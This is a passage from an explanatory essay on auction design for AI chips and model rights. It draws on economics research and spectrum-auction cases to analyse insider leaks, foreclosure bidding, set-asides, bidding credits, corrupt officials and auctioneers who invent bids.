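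Revenue can also look embarrassingly low. In the two-lot example, A pays $8 million for chips it values at $20 million. Ausubel imagines the headlines if a government sold a licence for $100 million to a company whose sealed bid showed it would have paid $1 billion. The comparison is partly unfair, because the company would not have bid $1 billion under another rule. In the five-licence example, the Vickrey rule earns $385 million, which is less than the $425 million uniform pricing would earn from honest bids but $10 million more than it earns after demand reduction.

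The sealed version also forces winners to reveal how much they would have paid. Nvidia could use that knowledge when setting the reserve price in its next sale or negotiating over networking equipment and other products. A company that foresaw this might shade its bids after all. If the seller keeps the bids secret, the auction operator can read them and invent a bid just below the winner's to push up the price.

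Ausubel's open auction removes part of this problem, because a winner reveals only that it was still willing to buy when the sale ended. It also suits a company with a limited budget. Suppose the bidder that wins three licences has only $240 million. It would pay $225 million in either auction, but to win three in the sealed one, it has to state that it would buy three at $85 million each, or $255 million in total. In the open auction, it has already bought two licences at lower prices by the time the price reaches $85 million. Ausubel adds that when several bidders have tight budgets, the open auction may do better or worse than the sealed one.

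Bidding under several names does not help a company here, though it can defeat the Vickrey rule in package auctions. If A bid $10 million for one lot under each of two names, it would pay $16 million instead of $8 million. But both versions assume that each extra lot is worth no more to a bidder than the one before, so they do not suit a developer that has no use for part of a cluster.

### What an insider could gain

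An insider who knows its rivals' bids gains the most under pay-as-bid. In the two-lot example, A makes an average profit of $10 million when it has to guess B's bid. If someone in the sales department told A what B had bid, A could take both lots for slightly more than B's bid, and its average profit would rise to about $13.9 million. If B learned A's bids instead, B's profit would rise from $3 million to about $5.9 million. Both increases assume that the other company suspects nothing.

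A leak is worth less under uniform pricing, but it still helps a company decide how far to reduce its demand. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to value a lot at $2 million or $8 million. Without a leak, A does best by bidding just over $2 million for its second lot, for an average profit of $12 million. If a leak revealed B's value, A would win both lots when that value was $2 million, bid for only one when it was $8 million, and make $13 million on average.

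Under the Vickrey rule or Ausubel's auction, A would bid $10 million for each lot in either case, so the leak would be worth nothing to it. This holds if companies know what the lots are worth to them and care only about their own purchases. A company that wants to hurt a competitor could still use a leak. If B knew A had bid $10 million, it could safely bid $9.9 million, lose, and raise A's bill from $8 million to $9.9 million. This is harder in Ausubel's auction, which has no file of maximum bids to leak. The auctioneer can also announce only the total demand at each price, and honest bidding remains an equilibrium.

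Other insiders have private information about the goods rather than the bids. A cloud company in which Nvidia had invested might hear early that a new generation of chips was coming, and would bid less for the current one. No pricing rule eliminates the value of that knowledge, but some reduce the risk to bidders who lack it. A company that overestimates the market pays its own high bid under pay-as-bid, but the same price as everyone else under uniform pricing. Friedman made this argument about Treasury dealers, whose research gave them an edge over other buyers, and the fall in the largest bidders' share during the trial is consistent with it. An open auction reduces the risk further, because an outsider can see demand falling as better-informed companies drop out, and can lower its own demand before it overpays.

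Ausubel's auction therefore seems the best of the four at limiting an insider's advantage, at least for identical lots that companies value mostly for their own use. Uniform pricing comes reasonably close when there are many bidders and a sensible reserve price. With only a few large bidders, it lets them hold the price down and may also help them divide the lots by tacit agreement. Pay-as-bid gives bidders less reason to cut their demand, but it makes a contact in the seller's sales department more valuable than the other three rules do.

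## Fairness between large and small bidders

A start-up could call an auction unfair even if nobody had leaked a bid, because "fair" can refer to several conflicting aims. It can mean that every bidder faces the same rules, that everyone pays the same price for the same good, that the goods go to whoever values them most, or that small companies have a real chance of winning.

Suppose a chipmaker sells three identical lots. A large company would pay $10 million for each of two lots, a mid-sized company $8 million for one, and a start-up $7 million for one. Under Vickrey pricing, the large company wins two lots and the mid-sized company wins the other, which creates the most value. Each pays $7 million in total, so the large company pays half as much per lot as the mid-sized company.

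Uniform pricing with a reserve of $5 million allocates the lots the same way, with both winners paying $7 million per lot and the start-up still getting nothing. If no company could buy more than one lot, all three would get one at the reserve price, but the start-up's lot would be worth $3 million more to the large company. The chipmaker could instead set aside a lot for start-ups, but then bidders would face different rules. A published preference like this is not favouritism, since the rules allow it, but the large company might reasonably think it unfair.

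A bid is only a rough measure of how useful the chips would be, because companies also bid more if they have more money or if winning would keep a competitor out of their market.

### Paying to keep a competitor out

In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued that a monopolist may outspend newcomers for a patent even when it is worse than they are at research. Suppose one deployer has a market to itself and earns $10 million a year. A developer auctions a one-year right to a model that would let a newcomer compete. If the newcomer wins, each company earns $4 million. The newcomer therefore bids up to $4 million, while the incumbent bids up to $6 million, the profit it would lose. The incumbent wins even if it never uses the model. Mayo and Sappington (2016) distinguish the "use value" of a scarce input from its "foreclosure value", which comes from keeping the input from rivals. The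 incumbent's whole bid in this example is foreclosure value.

This works because the monopoly profit of $10 million exceeds the $8 million the two competitors would earn together. Competition usually reduces total profit, but a newcomer that serves different customers may increase it. If, with both in the market, the incumbent would still earn $8 million and the newcomer would earn $4 million, the incumbent would bid only $2 million and lose.

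The argument also fails when the newcomer can enter the market another way. If two equally good models are on sale, the incumbent would have to buy both at about $4 million each, and the $8 million total is more than the $6 million it stands to lose. Because the leading models have close rivals, such as Kimi K3, buying model rights is a less attractive way to block a competitor. Buying up chips during a shortage seems a more plausible way to do so.

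Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the argument assumes nobody can sell a patent after winning it. If companies can, the more efficient researcher always wins the race. But resale would not necessarily bring competition. In the example, a newcomer that won the right would gain more by selling it to the incumbent for $5 million than by using it. According to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Gilbert and Newbery also assumed a race without luck, in which the slightest lead is enough to win. An auction fits that assumption better than research does, since the highest bidder is certain to win.

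An incumbent has more to protect if it already owns a lot. In a model by Cramton, Kwerel and colleagues (2011), in *Using Spectrum Auctions to Enhance Competition in Wireless Services*, each licence earns π(1) if one company owns them all and π(2) if there are two companies. An incumbent with M licences would pay up to

V = (M + 1)π(1) − Mπ(2)

for one more, while a newcomer would pay only π(2). If the incumbent has three licences, and each earns $10 million without a competitor or $6 million with one, it would pay up to $22 million for a fourth. The newcomer would pay $6 million. With several newcomers bidding, the price is about $6 million whether or not the incumbent may bid, so the seller could exclude it at no cost. If taking part in the auction is expensive, newcomers that expect to lose will stay away, and excluding the incumbent would then raise the price.

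### Dividing chips between unequal rivals

Rey and Salant's *Allocating essential inputs* (2024) studies a regulator that distributes a scarce input between an incumbent and a weaker challenger. The model can apply to two deployers selling the same service. Suppose a deployer's cost per customer is $12 divided by the number of chip clusters it has. The incumbent has four clusters and a cost of $3, while the challenger has two and a cost of $6. Customers choose the cheaper service, so the incumbent can charge just under $6.

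Two more clusters come up for sale. If the challenger gets both, the two companies' costs are equal and competition cuts the price to $3. If the incumbent gets both, its cost falls to $2, but it can still charge $6. The incumbent would pay a lot to prevent competition, but the challenger would bid nothing because it would make no profit even with both clusters. The incumbent therefore gets them for free, and customers gain nothing from the extra chips.

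Rey and Salant find that the incumbent wins everything in each standard format they examine, including Vickrey and rising-price auctions. Selling small lots one at a time can be worse, because the incumbent may pay nothing even when the challenger could have overtaken it by winning all the lots.

A regulator that cares only about consumers should make the two companies' costs as equal as possible. But one that gives revenue more than half as much weight as consumers should leave one company with some advantage, because equal competitors have no profits to pay for the input. The regulator would also like to give a weaker challenger more, but it has to estimate costs, so a stronger challenger could pretend to be weak. In a later presentation of the same work, Salant and Rey (2025) conclude that a regulator that is very uncertain about costs and cares mostly about consumers should ignore what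 the companies report or bid, which leaves "no role for auctions".

That conclusion depends on the cheaper company taking every customer. Deployers usually offer somewhat different products, and there are more than two of them. In *When Can Auctions Maximize Post-Auction Welfare?*, Kasberger (2023) finds that with three or more companies, a Vickrey auction is best for consumers exactly when it is also best for the companies' combined profits. When it is not best for consumers, limiting how many licences each company can win can fix this. A regulator that ignored bids would also have to rely on its own estimates of companies' costs, which companies would lobby to influence.

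### Purchase limits and set-asides

A purchase limit caps the share of a sale that one bidder may win, as in US Treasury auctions, where the limit is 35 per cent. In the cluster example, a limit of one cluster per company would leave the incumbent with five clusters and the challenger with three, and the price would fall to $4. A limit of four clusters on each company's total holdings would do better, because both new clusters would go to the challenger and the price would fall to $3. But a chipmaker could enforce this limit only if it knew how many chips its customers had bought or rented from other suppliers.

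Limits can also prevent a bidder from winning lots that are worth more together. The developer in the earlier training example valued three linked lots at $30 million but two at only $8 million. With a limit of two lots, the best possible division of the cluster would be worth $20 million. A seller could also favour one company by setting the limit just high enough for its plans but too low for its rival's.

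A set-aside reserves some lots for a particular group, such as small companies, and may even increase revenue. Ayres and Cramton (1995), in *The Case for Affirmative Action*, imagine two strong bidders who would each pay $100 million for a licence and two weak ones who would each pay $50 million. If two licences are for sale, the strong bidders win both for slightly more than $50 million each. If the seller reserves one for the weak bidders, it sells for about $50 million, while the strong bidders compete for the other and push its price to about $100 million. Revenue rises from about $100 million to about $150 million. But the total value of the licences to their owners falls from $200 million to $150 million, because one goes to a bidder who values it less.

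The seller can also help a friend through its definition of the eligible group. In a Canadian spectrum auction, "new entrants" meant everyone except the three largest national operators, so established regional companies qualified too. In the American auction that NextWave won, small businesses could have up to $125 million in annual revenue and $500 million in assets. A chipmaker could choose thresholds that admitted one cloud company and excluded a slightly larger one.

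Set-asides have not reliably created lasting competitors. According to Cramton and colleagues, the three largest bidders in the auction NextWave entered went bankrupt and the fourth missed its down payment. Together they had made about three quarters of the $10 billion in winning bids, and most of the spectrum lay unused for almost ten years. The FCC's instalment plan contributed by encouraging companies to bid money they did not have. Chips tied up in bankruptcy for that long would be obsolete well before they were released.

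Rey and Salant report that the Netherlands attracted two new bidders with a set-aside, but the one that won later merged with an incumbent. Austria reserved two blocks, but nobody bid for them. Across European auctions, operators with larger market shares tended to win more spectrum (a correlation of 0.67), even though most of the auctions had limits or set-asides. Rey and Salant therefore prefer limiting further concentration to trying to attract newcomers. They also warn that reserve prices can put newcomers off, although a reserve price is one of the main defences against demand reduction. Set-asides might work somewhat better in the AI market, where a start-up may need less capital than a new mobile operator because it can rent computing power instead of building a national network.

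### Bidding credits

A bidding credit is a discount for favoured bidders. With a 25 per cent credit, a company that wins with a bid of $100 million pays $75 million. In the monopoly example, the newcomer would pay at most $4 million, so this credit would let it bid up to $5.33 million. The incumbent would still win but would pay $5.33 million instead of $4 million. The newcomer would win only with a credit of more than a third.

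Ayres and Cramton found a similar effect in a 1994 auction of paging licences. Companies owned by women or minorities got a 40 per cent credit on certain licences and could pay in instalments, which together were worth about half the price. PageMart had the highest bids on five other licences, at $76 million in total. Then a minority-controlled company found the licences it was bidding on too expensive and started bidding on PageMart's five instead. PageMart still won them, but had to pay $93 million.

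After subtracting the subsidies, Ayres and Cramton estimated that the government gained about $15 million. In a later article, *Deficit Reduction Through Diversity*, they put the gain at $45 million. The first estimate came from comparing prices with those in an earlier auction of similar licences, so other changes between the two sales could explain part of the price difference. PageMart's bill is more direct evidence, though it concerns only one bidder.

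Higher auction revenue does not guarantee more competition afterwards. Cramton also co-wrote the 2011 study, which concluded that small-business credits in US spectrum auctions had not had a major effect on competition in the wireless market. One reason may be that companies with the same credit bid against each other until the higher price cancels the discount. If two companies with a 25 per cent credit each value a licence at $100 million, they can bid the price up to about $133 million, and the winner pays $100 million after the credit.

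A credit can also give a licence to a less efficient company, and officials have to decide how large the credit should be and who gets it. Cramton and colleagues expect any official estimate of what a new competitor is worth to attract lobbying. They also describe how an incumbent could claim the credit through a front company that looks independent but acts for the incumbent. In the monopoly example, the front could win at $5.33 million and pay only $4 million. The incumbent would keep its monopoly and the seller would lose the extra revenue.

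### DISH and its small partners

In late 2014 the FCC opened an auction with a 25 per cent credit for companies whose revenue averaged no more than $15 million a year. Two new companies, Northstar and SNR, won 43.5 per cent of the licences with bids totalling $13.3 billion and claimed about $3.3 billion in credits. Their main investor was DISH, a telecommunications company with annual revenue of more than $13 billion.

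*Northstar Wireless, LLC and SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* (Millett, 2022), a federal appeals court's opinion, described DISH's arrangement with the two companies. DISH owned 85 per cent of each company and financed about 98 per cent of their bids. It was to build and run their networks, and neither company could pay an employee more than $200,000 without its permission. Each had one 30-day window, five years after getting its licences, to sell itself to DISH at a guaranteed profit. If it did not sell then, it would owe billions of dollars within two years and have little revenue to pay them with.

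The FCC refused the credits in August 2015 because it found that DISH controlled both companies. In 2017 the court accepted that finding but ordered the agency to give the companies a chance to change their agreements. They did, but the FCC refused again, and the court upheld that refusal in 2022. RCR Wireless' *Dish-backed firms lose $3.3 billion in bidding credits, FCC confirms* reports that Ajit Pai, then the FCC's chairman, said the companies had "made a mockery" of the small-business programme. The dispute was about who would benefit from the credits. The Phoenix Center, a think tank that supported Northstar and SNR in court, argued instead that the credits were not unusually large for a $45 billion auction, which may be true.

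Northstar and SNR paid full price for some licences and defaulted on others, which the FCC did not resell until June 2026. The FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026) reported that the sale raised $3.57 billion. Broadband Breakfast's *Verizon Accounts for 88 Percent of AWS-3 Auction Spending* attributed 88 per cent of the spending to Verizon, one of the country's largest operators. DISH's parent company, EchoStar, would have owed the difference if the sale had raised less than $2.9 billion. Fierce Network's *Verizon emerges as biggest winner in AWS-3 auction* reported that EchoStar basically kept bidding until the total reached that figure. The FCC (2026) confirmed that EchoStar then owed nothing more under its settlement with the government.

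The FCC did stop DISH's partners from collecting the credits, but the case took seven years, and it took eleven for the licences to get new owners. The delay was partly because the FCC checked who qualified only after the auction. A seller of chips would have to check beforehand, which would be difficult. A cloud company could finance a start-up, let it win discounted chips and then rent all of their computing time. But genuine start-ups also depend on large investors, who want some say in how their money is spent. The FCC judges control case by case, so officials have room to approve one company's investor and reject another's. Its staff had earlier given credits to small companies that their investors supervised extensively. When the FCC tightened its rules on control, fewer small businesses took part.

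### Lotteries for companies short of money

A start-up may lose an auction only because it cannot borrow. It might know that a batch of chips would earn it $9 million but be unable to convince a lender. *Assigning Resources to Budget-Constrained Agents* (Che, Gale and Kim, 2012) examines whether a lottery would do better than a market in such cases.

Suppose 1,000 companies each want one of 250 lots. The value of a lot to each company is anywhere between zero and $10 million, and so is the company's budget, with no connection between the two. In a uniform-price auction, the price is $5 million. Half the companies can afford that, and half of those want a lot at that price. The formulas of Che and colleagues then give these averages:

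| Method | Average value of a lot to its final owner |
|---|---|
| Free lottery, no resale | $5.0 million |
| Uniform-price auction | $7.5 million |
| Free lottery, resale allowed | $7.8 million |
| Best possible allocation | $8.75 million |

The lottery with resale beats the auction because some winners are companies with little money but a very good use for the chips, and these companies keep their chips. Winners with little use for the chips sell them for about $5.7 million per lot. If resale is banned, many lots stay with companies that barely need them.

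The improvement over the auction is only about 4 per cent in this example, though it can grow as budgets become more unequal. The seller gives up $1.25 billion to achieve it. Che and colleagues do not count that as a loss, because the money only changes hands, but a private chipmaker would count it as one. Their model also assumes many small buyers with no market power. If an incumbent wants chips mainly to keep them from a competitor, resale lets it buy them from the lottery's winners.

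Resale attracts speculators, as it did in the FCC's cellular lotteries. Che and Gale recognise in *Market versus Non-Market Assignment of Initial Ownership* (2006) that speculation undermines the scheme. In the 2012 study, the best scheme for very tight budgets taxes resale and uses the revenue to pay companies to stay out if they have little use for the good.

Kim and Lee argue in *Assigning Property Rights to Scarce Resources when Individual Wealth Levels are Observable* that a government that can observe wealth can do better than a lottery by serving the poorest first and allowing resale. *Financial constraints and verification* (2021) considers a seller that can check budgets at a cost. The seller gives buyers with small budgets a deeper discount and inspects some of them at random. But a company's wealth is easier to disguise than a person's. Northstar and SNR had almost no revenue,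 so they would have been among the first served under a poorest-first rule.

The organiser of a lottery could let a favoured company enter under several names. A company could also do this without the organiser's help.

### When nobody can count the bidders

*Reversing Reserve Logic* (Odahara, 2026) proposes a rule for sellers that cannot tell how many real bidders they have. In one of its examples, small research teams with little cash compete with a commercial buyer for time on an accelerator. The buyer would gain less from the time but can post larger deposits and open any number of accounts. The operator wants to serve the teams but cannot tell which accounts are theirs.

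Each account posts a deposit up to a fixed maximum, and only the account with the highest deposit can win. The rule ignores the number of accounts and looks only at each account's deposit and the highest deposit among its rivals. Suppose there are two teams, the maximum is $100,000, and each team can afford anywhere from zero to that amount. The slot is worth $150,000 to a team and $120,000 to the commercial buyer. By Odahara's formulas, this is what happens to an account that leads with a deposit of $100,000:

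| Runner-up's deposit | Slot | Leader's deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Below about $59,000 | Goes to the leader | Refunded |
| About $59,000 to $74,000 | Goes to the leader | Kept by the operator |
| Above about $74,000 | Goes to nobody | Kept by the operator |

Unlike an ordinary reserve price, which rejects a leader whose bid is too low, this rule can reject a leader because the runner-up's deposit is too high. The commercial buyer would face two teams, but a team faces only one other team if the commercial buyer stays out. A high runner-up deposit therefore suggests that the leader is the commercial buyer. With K teams, a runner-up deposit of m is K/(K − 1) × F(m) times as likely when the commercial buyer leads as when a team leads with the same deposit, where F(m) is the share of teams that can afford no more than m.

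If the commercial buyer posted $100,000, it would get the slot about 54 per cent of the time, which is worth $65,000 on average, and lose its deposit about 65 per cent of the time, at an average cost of $65,000. It would only break even, so it would have no reason to take part. A team that posted the same amount would get the slot about 74 per cent of the time, lose its deposit 41 per cent of the time and gain about $70,000 on average.

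Holding the slot back can help the teams even when the operator could deter the commercial buyer without holding it back. If the operator always gave the leader the slot, it would have to keep deposits more often, including when the runner-up's deposit was fairly low and the leader was probably a team.

But an honest team can lose $100,000 and get nothing, while the accelerator sits idle. Odahara proves that the rule is best for the teams, but compares it only with other rules that ignore account numbers and never pass the slot to the runner-up. The proof covers a single slot that is worth the same to every team, and there is no trial with real bidders. The calculation also gives no weight to the commercial buyer's gains, so the operator is deciding whose interests count.

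A dishonest operator that disliked the leading team could abuse the rule by posting a deposit of $80,000 under a false name, which would deny the team the slot. A competitor that tried this would lose its deposit, but the operator would forfeit the money to itself.

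## Favouritism by whoever runs the auction

Whoever runs an auction still has to make several decisions that the bids do not settle, and could use each one to favour a bidder. All the examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Decision | How the operator could help one company |
|---|---|
| Who may bid | A government's safety assessor fails a start-up for a weakness it overlooks in a large cloud company |
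| What a lot contains | A chipmaker sells only clusters that need liquid cooling, which one customer has already installed |
| How to score quality | An official selling model rights gives a friend's security plan nine out of ten and a rival's equally good plan six |
| Who sees bids early | A sales manager tells a favoured deployer the highest bid an hour before the deadline |
| When the sale closes | A developer extends the deadline because its preferred customer is still raising money |
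| What changes afterwards | A developer lets the winner exceed its usage limit for free |

A seller can fix the lots and the closing time months ahead, which would have stopped India's telecoms minister from moving his cut-off date. But this doesn't stop an official from writing criteria to suit one company before the sale is announced. *Public markets tailored for the cartel* describes repeated sales in which the criteria change each time to suit the company whose turn it is to win.

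### Officials who judge quality

In the 1980s many American states made electricity companies buy power through competitive bidding, with published weights for price, reliability and other factors. The companies chose the weights themselves. *Auction Design and Favoritism* (Laffont and Tirole, 1989) reports that Virginia Power gave economic factors 70 per cent of the weight, while Boston Edison gave price 25 per cent. The companies also judged how likely a supplier was to go bankrupt.

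In Laffont and Tirole's model, a government wants one of two companies to carry out a project and relies on an agency to say which would do it better. Suppose the better company's work is worth $10 million more but costs $7 million more. If raising each dollar in tax does 30 cents of economic damage, the extra cost is $9.1 million, so the government should still choose the better company. Price is more likely to decide the choice when only the companies know their own costs, because a government that often picks the costlier company makes it easier for an efficient one to overstate its costs and still win.

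If the agency may be corrupt, the best rule depends on whether the government can check the agency's evidence. Nobody can check "soft" information, such as an impression that a company is trustworthy. The government can verify "hard" information when it sees it, so the agency can hide this information but not invent it.

Laffont and Tirole conclude that the government should ignore soft information and choose on price, because the agency gains nothing by telling the truth. They call this an extreme case, since an agency that cared about the quality of the work could still give a useful report. With hard information, if the agency can collude with only one of the companies, the government should pick the other whenever costs are equal and the agency has produced no evidence. The agency then can't help its favoured company by hiding evidence. If the agency could collude with either company,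 the government should pay it for evidence when quality differs a lot, and rely more on price when the difference is small.

Burguet and Che (2004), in *Competitive procurement with corruption*, consider an official who has no favourite and helps whichever company offers the larger bribe. The official can exaggerate that company's quality by up to an amount m. Their model is about purchases, but the same mathematics applies to a sale. Suppose a government sells a permit and scores each bid as the payment offered plus the dollar value of the company's safeguards. Company A can afford a score $3 million higher than company B can. Call this advantage Δ. If m is more than a third of Δ, A wins with probability

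1/2 + Δ/(6m).

These are the average results, in millions of dollars:

| Official's power (m) | A's chance of winning | A's profit | B's profit | Bribe | Government's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 100% | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | +1.0 |
| 3 | 67% | 2.7 | 0.7 | 3.0 | −4.3 |
| 9 | 56% | 5.6 | 3.6 | 9.0 | −16.4 |

A slightly corruptible official helps the government, because A bids more so that B cannot win with a bribe. With a more powerful official, the companies compete in bribes instead of bids, and the government loses more than the official receives. A large bribe does not guarantee that A wins, because an offer with a larger bribe beats one with a slightly better score but loses to one whose score is better by more than the official can disguise. B can therefore vary its offers so that no cheap offer from A beats all of them.

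When m is more than about 1.24 times A's advantage, even A earns more than it would under an honest official. Neither company then has a reason to complain, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that the official was honest.

Burguet and Che recommend giving quality less weight than it deserves, which reduces the official's power to change the result. They also find that the government should preserve the stronger company's lead, and sometimes increase it, until the official cannot overturn it. But the government would need to know which company was stronger, and an official could misuse that judgment too.

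### Safety checks on bidders

Favouritism is hardest to prevent when judging safety, because the usual remedy is to rely less on the government's judgment. A government that ignored soft information about safety, or gave safety too little weight, might sell access to a dangerous model to a company that could not keep it secure.

Disqualifying a bidder is also more powerful than adjusting its score, because a disqualified bidder can't win by bidding more. Suppose three companies would pay $10 million, $9 million and $7 million for a permit with a reserve price of $5 million. Under Vickrey pricing, the first company should win and pay $9 million. If a corrupt assessor disqualifies the first two, the third gets the permit for $5 million. It gains $2 million and the government loses $4 million. This can happen even when the bidding itself is open. *Bid Manipulation in Open Procurement Auctions*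 (Charankevich) studies this kind of abuse in public purchasing, where a dishonest auctioneer disqualifies a favoured company's rivals while evaluating the bids.

Some safety requirements can rest on hard information. For example, an assessor can record whether a test team broke into a company's systems, and another expert can repeat the test. It is harder to verify a judgment that a company's staff are loyal or that its customers will not misuse a model. Under the White House's secret framework for new models, outsiders could not check either the test results or the judgments.

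A government could also divide the work between separate bodies. Laffont and Tirole describe how the US Air Force has one group rate the parts of each bid and a separate authority select the winner. For AI, one body could run the safety tests before anyone bid, without knowing which company it was testing, and another could run the auction. Hiding the companies' identities would be difficult when only a few companies operate large data centres.

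Rejected companies need a way to appeal, but they may be afraid to use it. Laffont and Tirole note that companies sometimes accept unfair treatment because they fear worse in later sales, and that the European Commission was considering anonymous complaints. A start-up that depends on one developer for its model would have the same fear.

Under Laffont and Tirole's rule for an agency with one friend, the friend's rivals would pass unless the assessor had evidence against them, so a rival with undiscovered weaknesses would also pass. A second, independent test for companies that failed seems safer. Suppose each test wrongly fails 10 per cent of safe companies and wrongly passes 10 per cent of unsafe ones. If the errors are independent, the second test cuts the share of safe companies wrongly shut out to 1 per cent, but raises the share of unsafe companies let in to 19 per cent. For a model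 that could help someone cause a catastrophe, a government might reasonably accept some unfairness to avoid letting in more unsafe companies.

Whoever runs the auction can also favour a bidder after the sale. *Corruption and competition in procurement* (Celentani and Ganuza, 2002) considers an official who chooses the supplier and later checks the quality of what it delivers. In exchange for a bribe, the official can let a company win by promising a certain quality and then overlook its failure to deliver it. Similarly, an AI deployer could win by promising expensive safeguards and then never be made to install them.

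The seller can also favour a bidder by cutting the price after the auction. Suppose a right is worth $8 million to a favoured deployer and $8.5 million to its rival. If the favourite knows that the seller will later waive $2 million in usage charges, it can bid up to $10 million and win an auction that looks fair. Publishing every later change to the terms would at least let the rival see the waiver.

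### Leaked bids

A company that learns its rivals' sealed bids can wait until they have all bid and then barely beat the best one. When officials leak bids, the last company to bid therefore wins unusually often. In a chapter of *Essays on Firms and Institutions* written with Andreyanov and Davidson, Korovkin (2018) used this pattern to estimate how often officials leaked bids in Russia. Their data covered 4.3 million auctions for small government contracts between 2011 and 2016 and included the time of every bid.

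If timing had nothing to do with winning, the last of three bidders would win a third of the time. In the data, the last bidder won 39.7 per cent of auctions and each of the others won 30.1 per cent. Suppose a favoured company bids last and wins in a share *a* of auctions, and the other auctions are honest. The last bidder then wins with probability *a* + (1 − *a*)/3 and each other bidder with probability (1 − *a*)/3. The difference is *a*, so the figures imply leaks in about 9.6 per cent of three-bidder auctions. The estimate for all auctions was 10.8 per cent, covering contracts worth up to $1.2 billion over the six years.

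A favoured company that knew the other bids from a leak could charge the government more than it would otherwise have dared, but honest companies cut their prices when they suspected a leak. The first effect was larger. Korovkin estimates that ending the leaks would lower prices by about 3 per cent, if the relationship in the data is causal.

The method assumes no link between when honest companies bid and how low they bid. Ivanov and Nesterov, in *Identifying Bid Leakage in Procurement Auctions*, found evidence against that assumption. Using machine learning and a weaker assumption, they estimated that bids were leaked in about 16 per cent of auctions.

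This kind of detection would be of little use in chip sales, which would have to rely on preventing leaks instead. With three bidders, it would take at least 200 auctions to distinguish a leak rate like Russia's from chance, and a chipmaker that sold every three months would need 50 years to hold that many.

A corrupt official can also take a bribe to let a company revise its bid after the deadline. Compte, Lambert-Mogiliansky and Verdier (2005), in *Corruption and Competition in Procurement Auctions*, show that this can cost the government far more than the bribe, because it helps companies agree on high prices.

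### Auctioneers who invent bids

An auctioneer in Connecticut once admitted charging an elderly customer his full bid on every lot he won. The customer should have paid only the second-highest bid, because it was a second-price auction (a Vickrey auction for one item). He had bid by post and could not tell that he was being overcharged. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) cites the case in its study of how auctioneers can cheat without being detected.

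"Credible Auctions: A Trilemma" models an operator who speaks to each bidder privately. Bidders see only their own conversation with the operator, whether they won and what they paid. The operator can break the rules as long as everything each bidder sees could also have happened if the rules had been followed. An auction is credible if the operator still does best by following the rules.

Ideally, a seller wants an auction that is credible, sealed-bid and strategy-proof, and that earns as much as possible on average. In a sealed-bid auction, each company bids once without seeing the other bids, which is quick and convenient. In a strategy-proof auction, a company can safely bid its true value, whatever the others do. Akbarpour and Li prove that no auction has all these properties, at least when bidders' values are private, independent and drawn from the same range, and only the winner pays.

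Suppose two companies want one lot of chips, and each could value it at anything from zero to $10 million. A reserve price of $5 million earns the most. One company values the lot at $9 million and the other at $6 million.

1. In a second-price auction, both companies bid honestly and the winner should pay $6 million. The operator can invent a bid of $8.9 million and charge that instead. If companies kept bidding honestly, cheating would raise the seller's average revenue from about $4.2 million to as much as $5.8 million.
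2. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. The operator cannot raise the price by lying, because the winner knows what it bid. But the companies now have to guess how far below their values to bid. The stronger one does best by bidding about $5.9 million, if it is right about the range of its rival's values and how its rival will bid.
3. In an ascending auction, the price rises until one company is left. Staying in until the price reaches its true value is each company's best strategy. When the weaker company quits at $6 million, the operator could pretend it was still bidding. But the operator knows only that the other company's value is between $6 million and $10 million. A price of $7 million would succeed three times out of four and earn $5.25 million on average, so it is better to stop at $6 million.

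| Format | Sealed-bid | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

Akbarpour and Li show that the first-price auction is the only credible sealed-bid format that maximises revenue. Under some technical conditions, the ascending auction is the only format that maximises revenue and is both credible and strategy-proof.

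If the reserve price were zero and the weaker company quit at $2 million, the operator could invent bids up to $5 million. The other company would still be bidding at that price five times out of eight, so average revenue would be about $3.1 million instead of $2 million. A chipmaker that lowered its reserve to help start-ups would therefore give its own auctioneer a reason to cheat.

Sellers do manipulate auctions to raise prices. Christie's and Sotheby's may legally call out fake bids to make demand look higher, and some online advertising exchanges have raised their minimum prices after seeing the bids. Major exchanges later switched to first-price auctions. *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021) predicts that bidders who expect cheating will bid in a second-price auction as if it were a first-price one, which removes the second-price format's main advantage. Cheating should be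 a bigger problem when bidders are not in the room or when a single seller has little reason to worry about its reputation, and both would be true of a dominant chipmaker taking bids online.

But the theorem covers only operators who want as much revenue as possible. A first-price auction does not stop an operator from helping a friend. If the friend bids $5 million and another company bids $5.9 million, the operator can tell the higher bidder that someone else offered more. In an ascending auction run by telephone, the operator can invent rival bids until the unwanted company quits. The seller loses money in both cases, but a corrupt employee may not care. An auction that is credible in this sense protects winners from being overcharged but gives much less protection to companies that should have won.

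### Public bids and digital envelopes

Both kinds of cheating become much harder if all companies announce their bids publicly at the same moment, because everyone can then see the highest bid and the correct price. But companies may not want competitors to know what they would pay, and public results can help a bidding ring check that its members keep their promises. A seller could publish the bids under code numbers, but that would make it harder to tell real bidders from invented ones.

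The reserve price should also be public. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) finds that even a first-price auction may not be credible if the seller has private information about its costs. For instance, a chipmaker could collect one company's bid and then quote the next company a reserve price just above it. The second company could not detect this, because a high reserve might reflect high costs. An ascending auction remains credible, and so does a sealed auction if the seller announces the timing or the reserve price to everyone.

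Amazon appears to have used hidden reserve prices when it auctioned spare computing capacity. It used to rent this capacity to customers who bid above a changing "spot price", which it published without explaining how it was set. In *Deconstructing Amazon EC2 Spot Instance Pricing* (2013), Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues analysed past prices and inferred that supply and demand usually had little to do with them. The prices looked as if Amazon had generated them at random within a narrow range, as a hidden reserve that kept changing. This is not evidence that Amazon favoured anyone, and a seller is entitled to set a reserve price. But some researchers had mistaken the price movements for changes in demand, and customers could easily have done the same.

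An operator that knows its customers well has more to gain from fake bids. Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden (2024), in *Shill-Proof Auctions*, look for formats in which a seller never profits from bidding under a false name, even if the seller knows what every company would pay. Among auctions that earn the most revenue, only the Dutch auction qualifies. In a Dutch auction the price falls until a company accepts it, so a fake bid ends the sale and leaves the seller with the goods. Banchio and colleagues find that the Dutch auction may still not be credible when the seller's costs are private.

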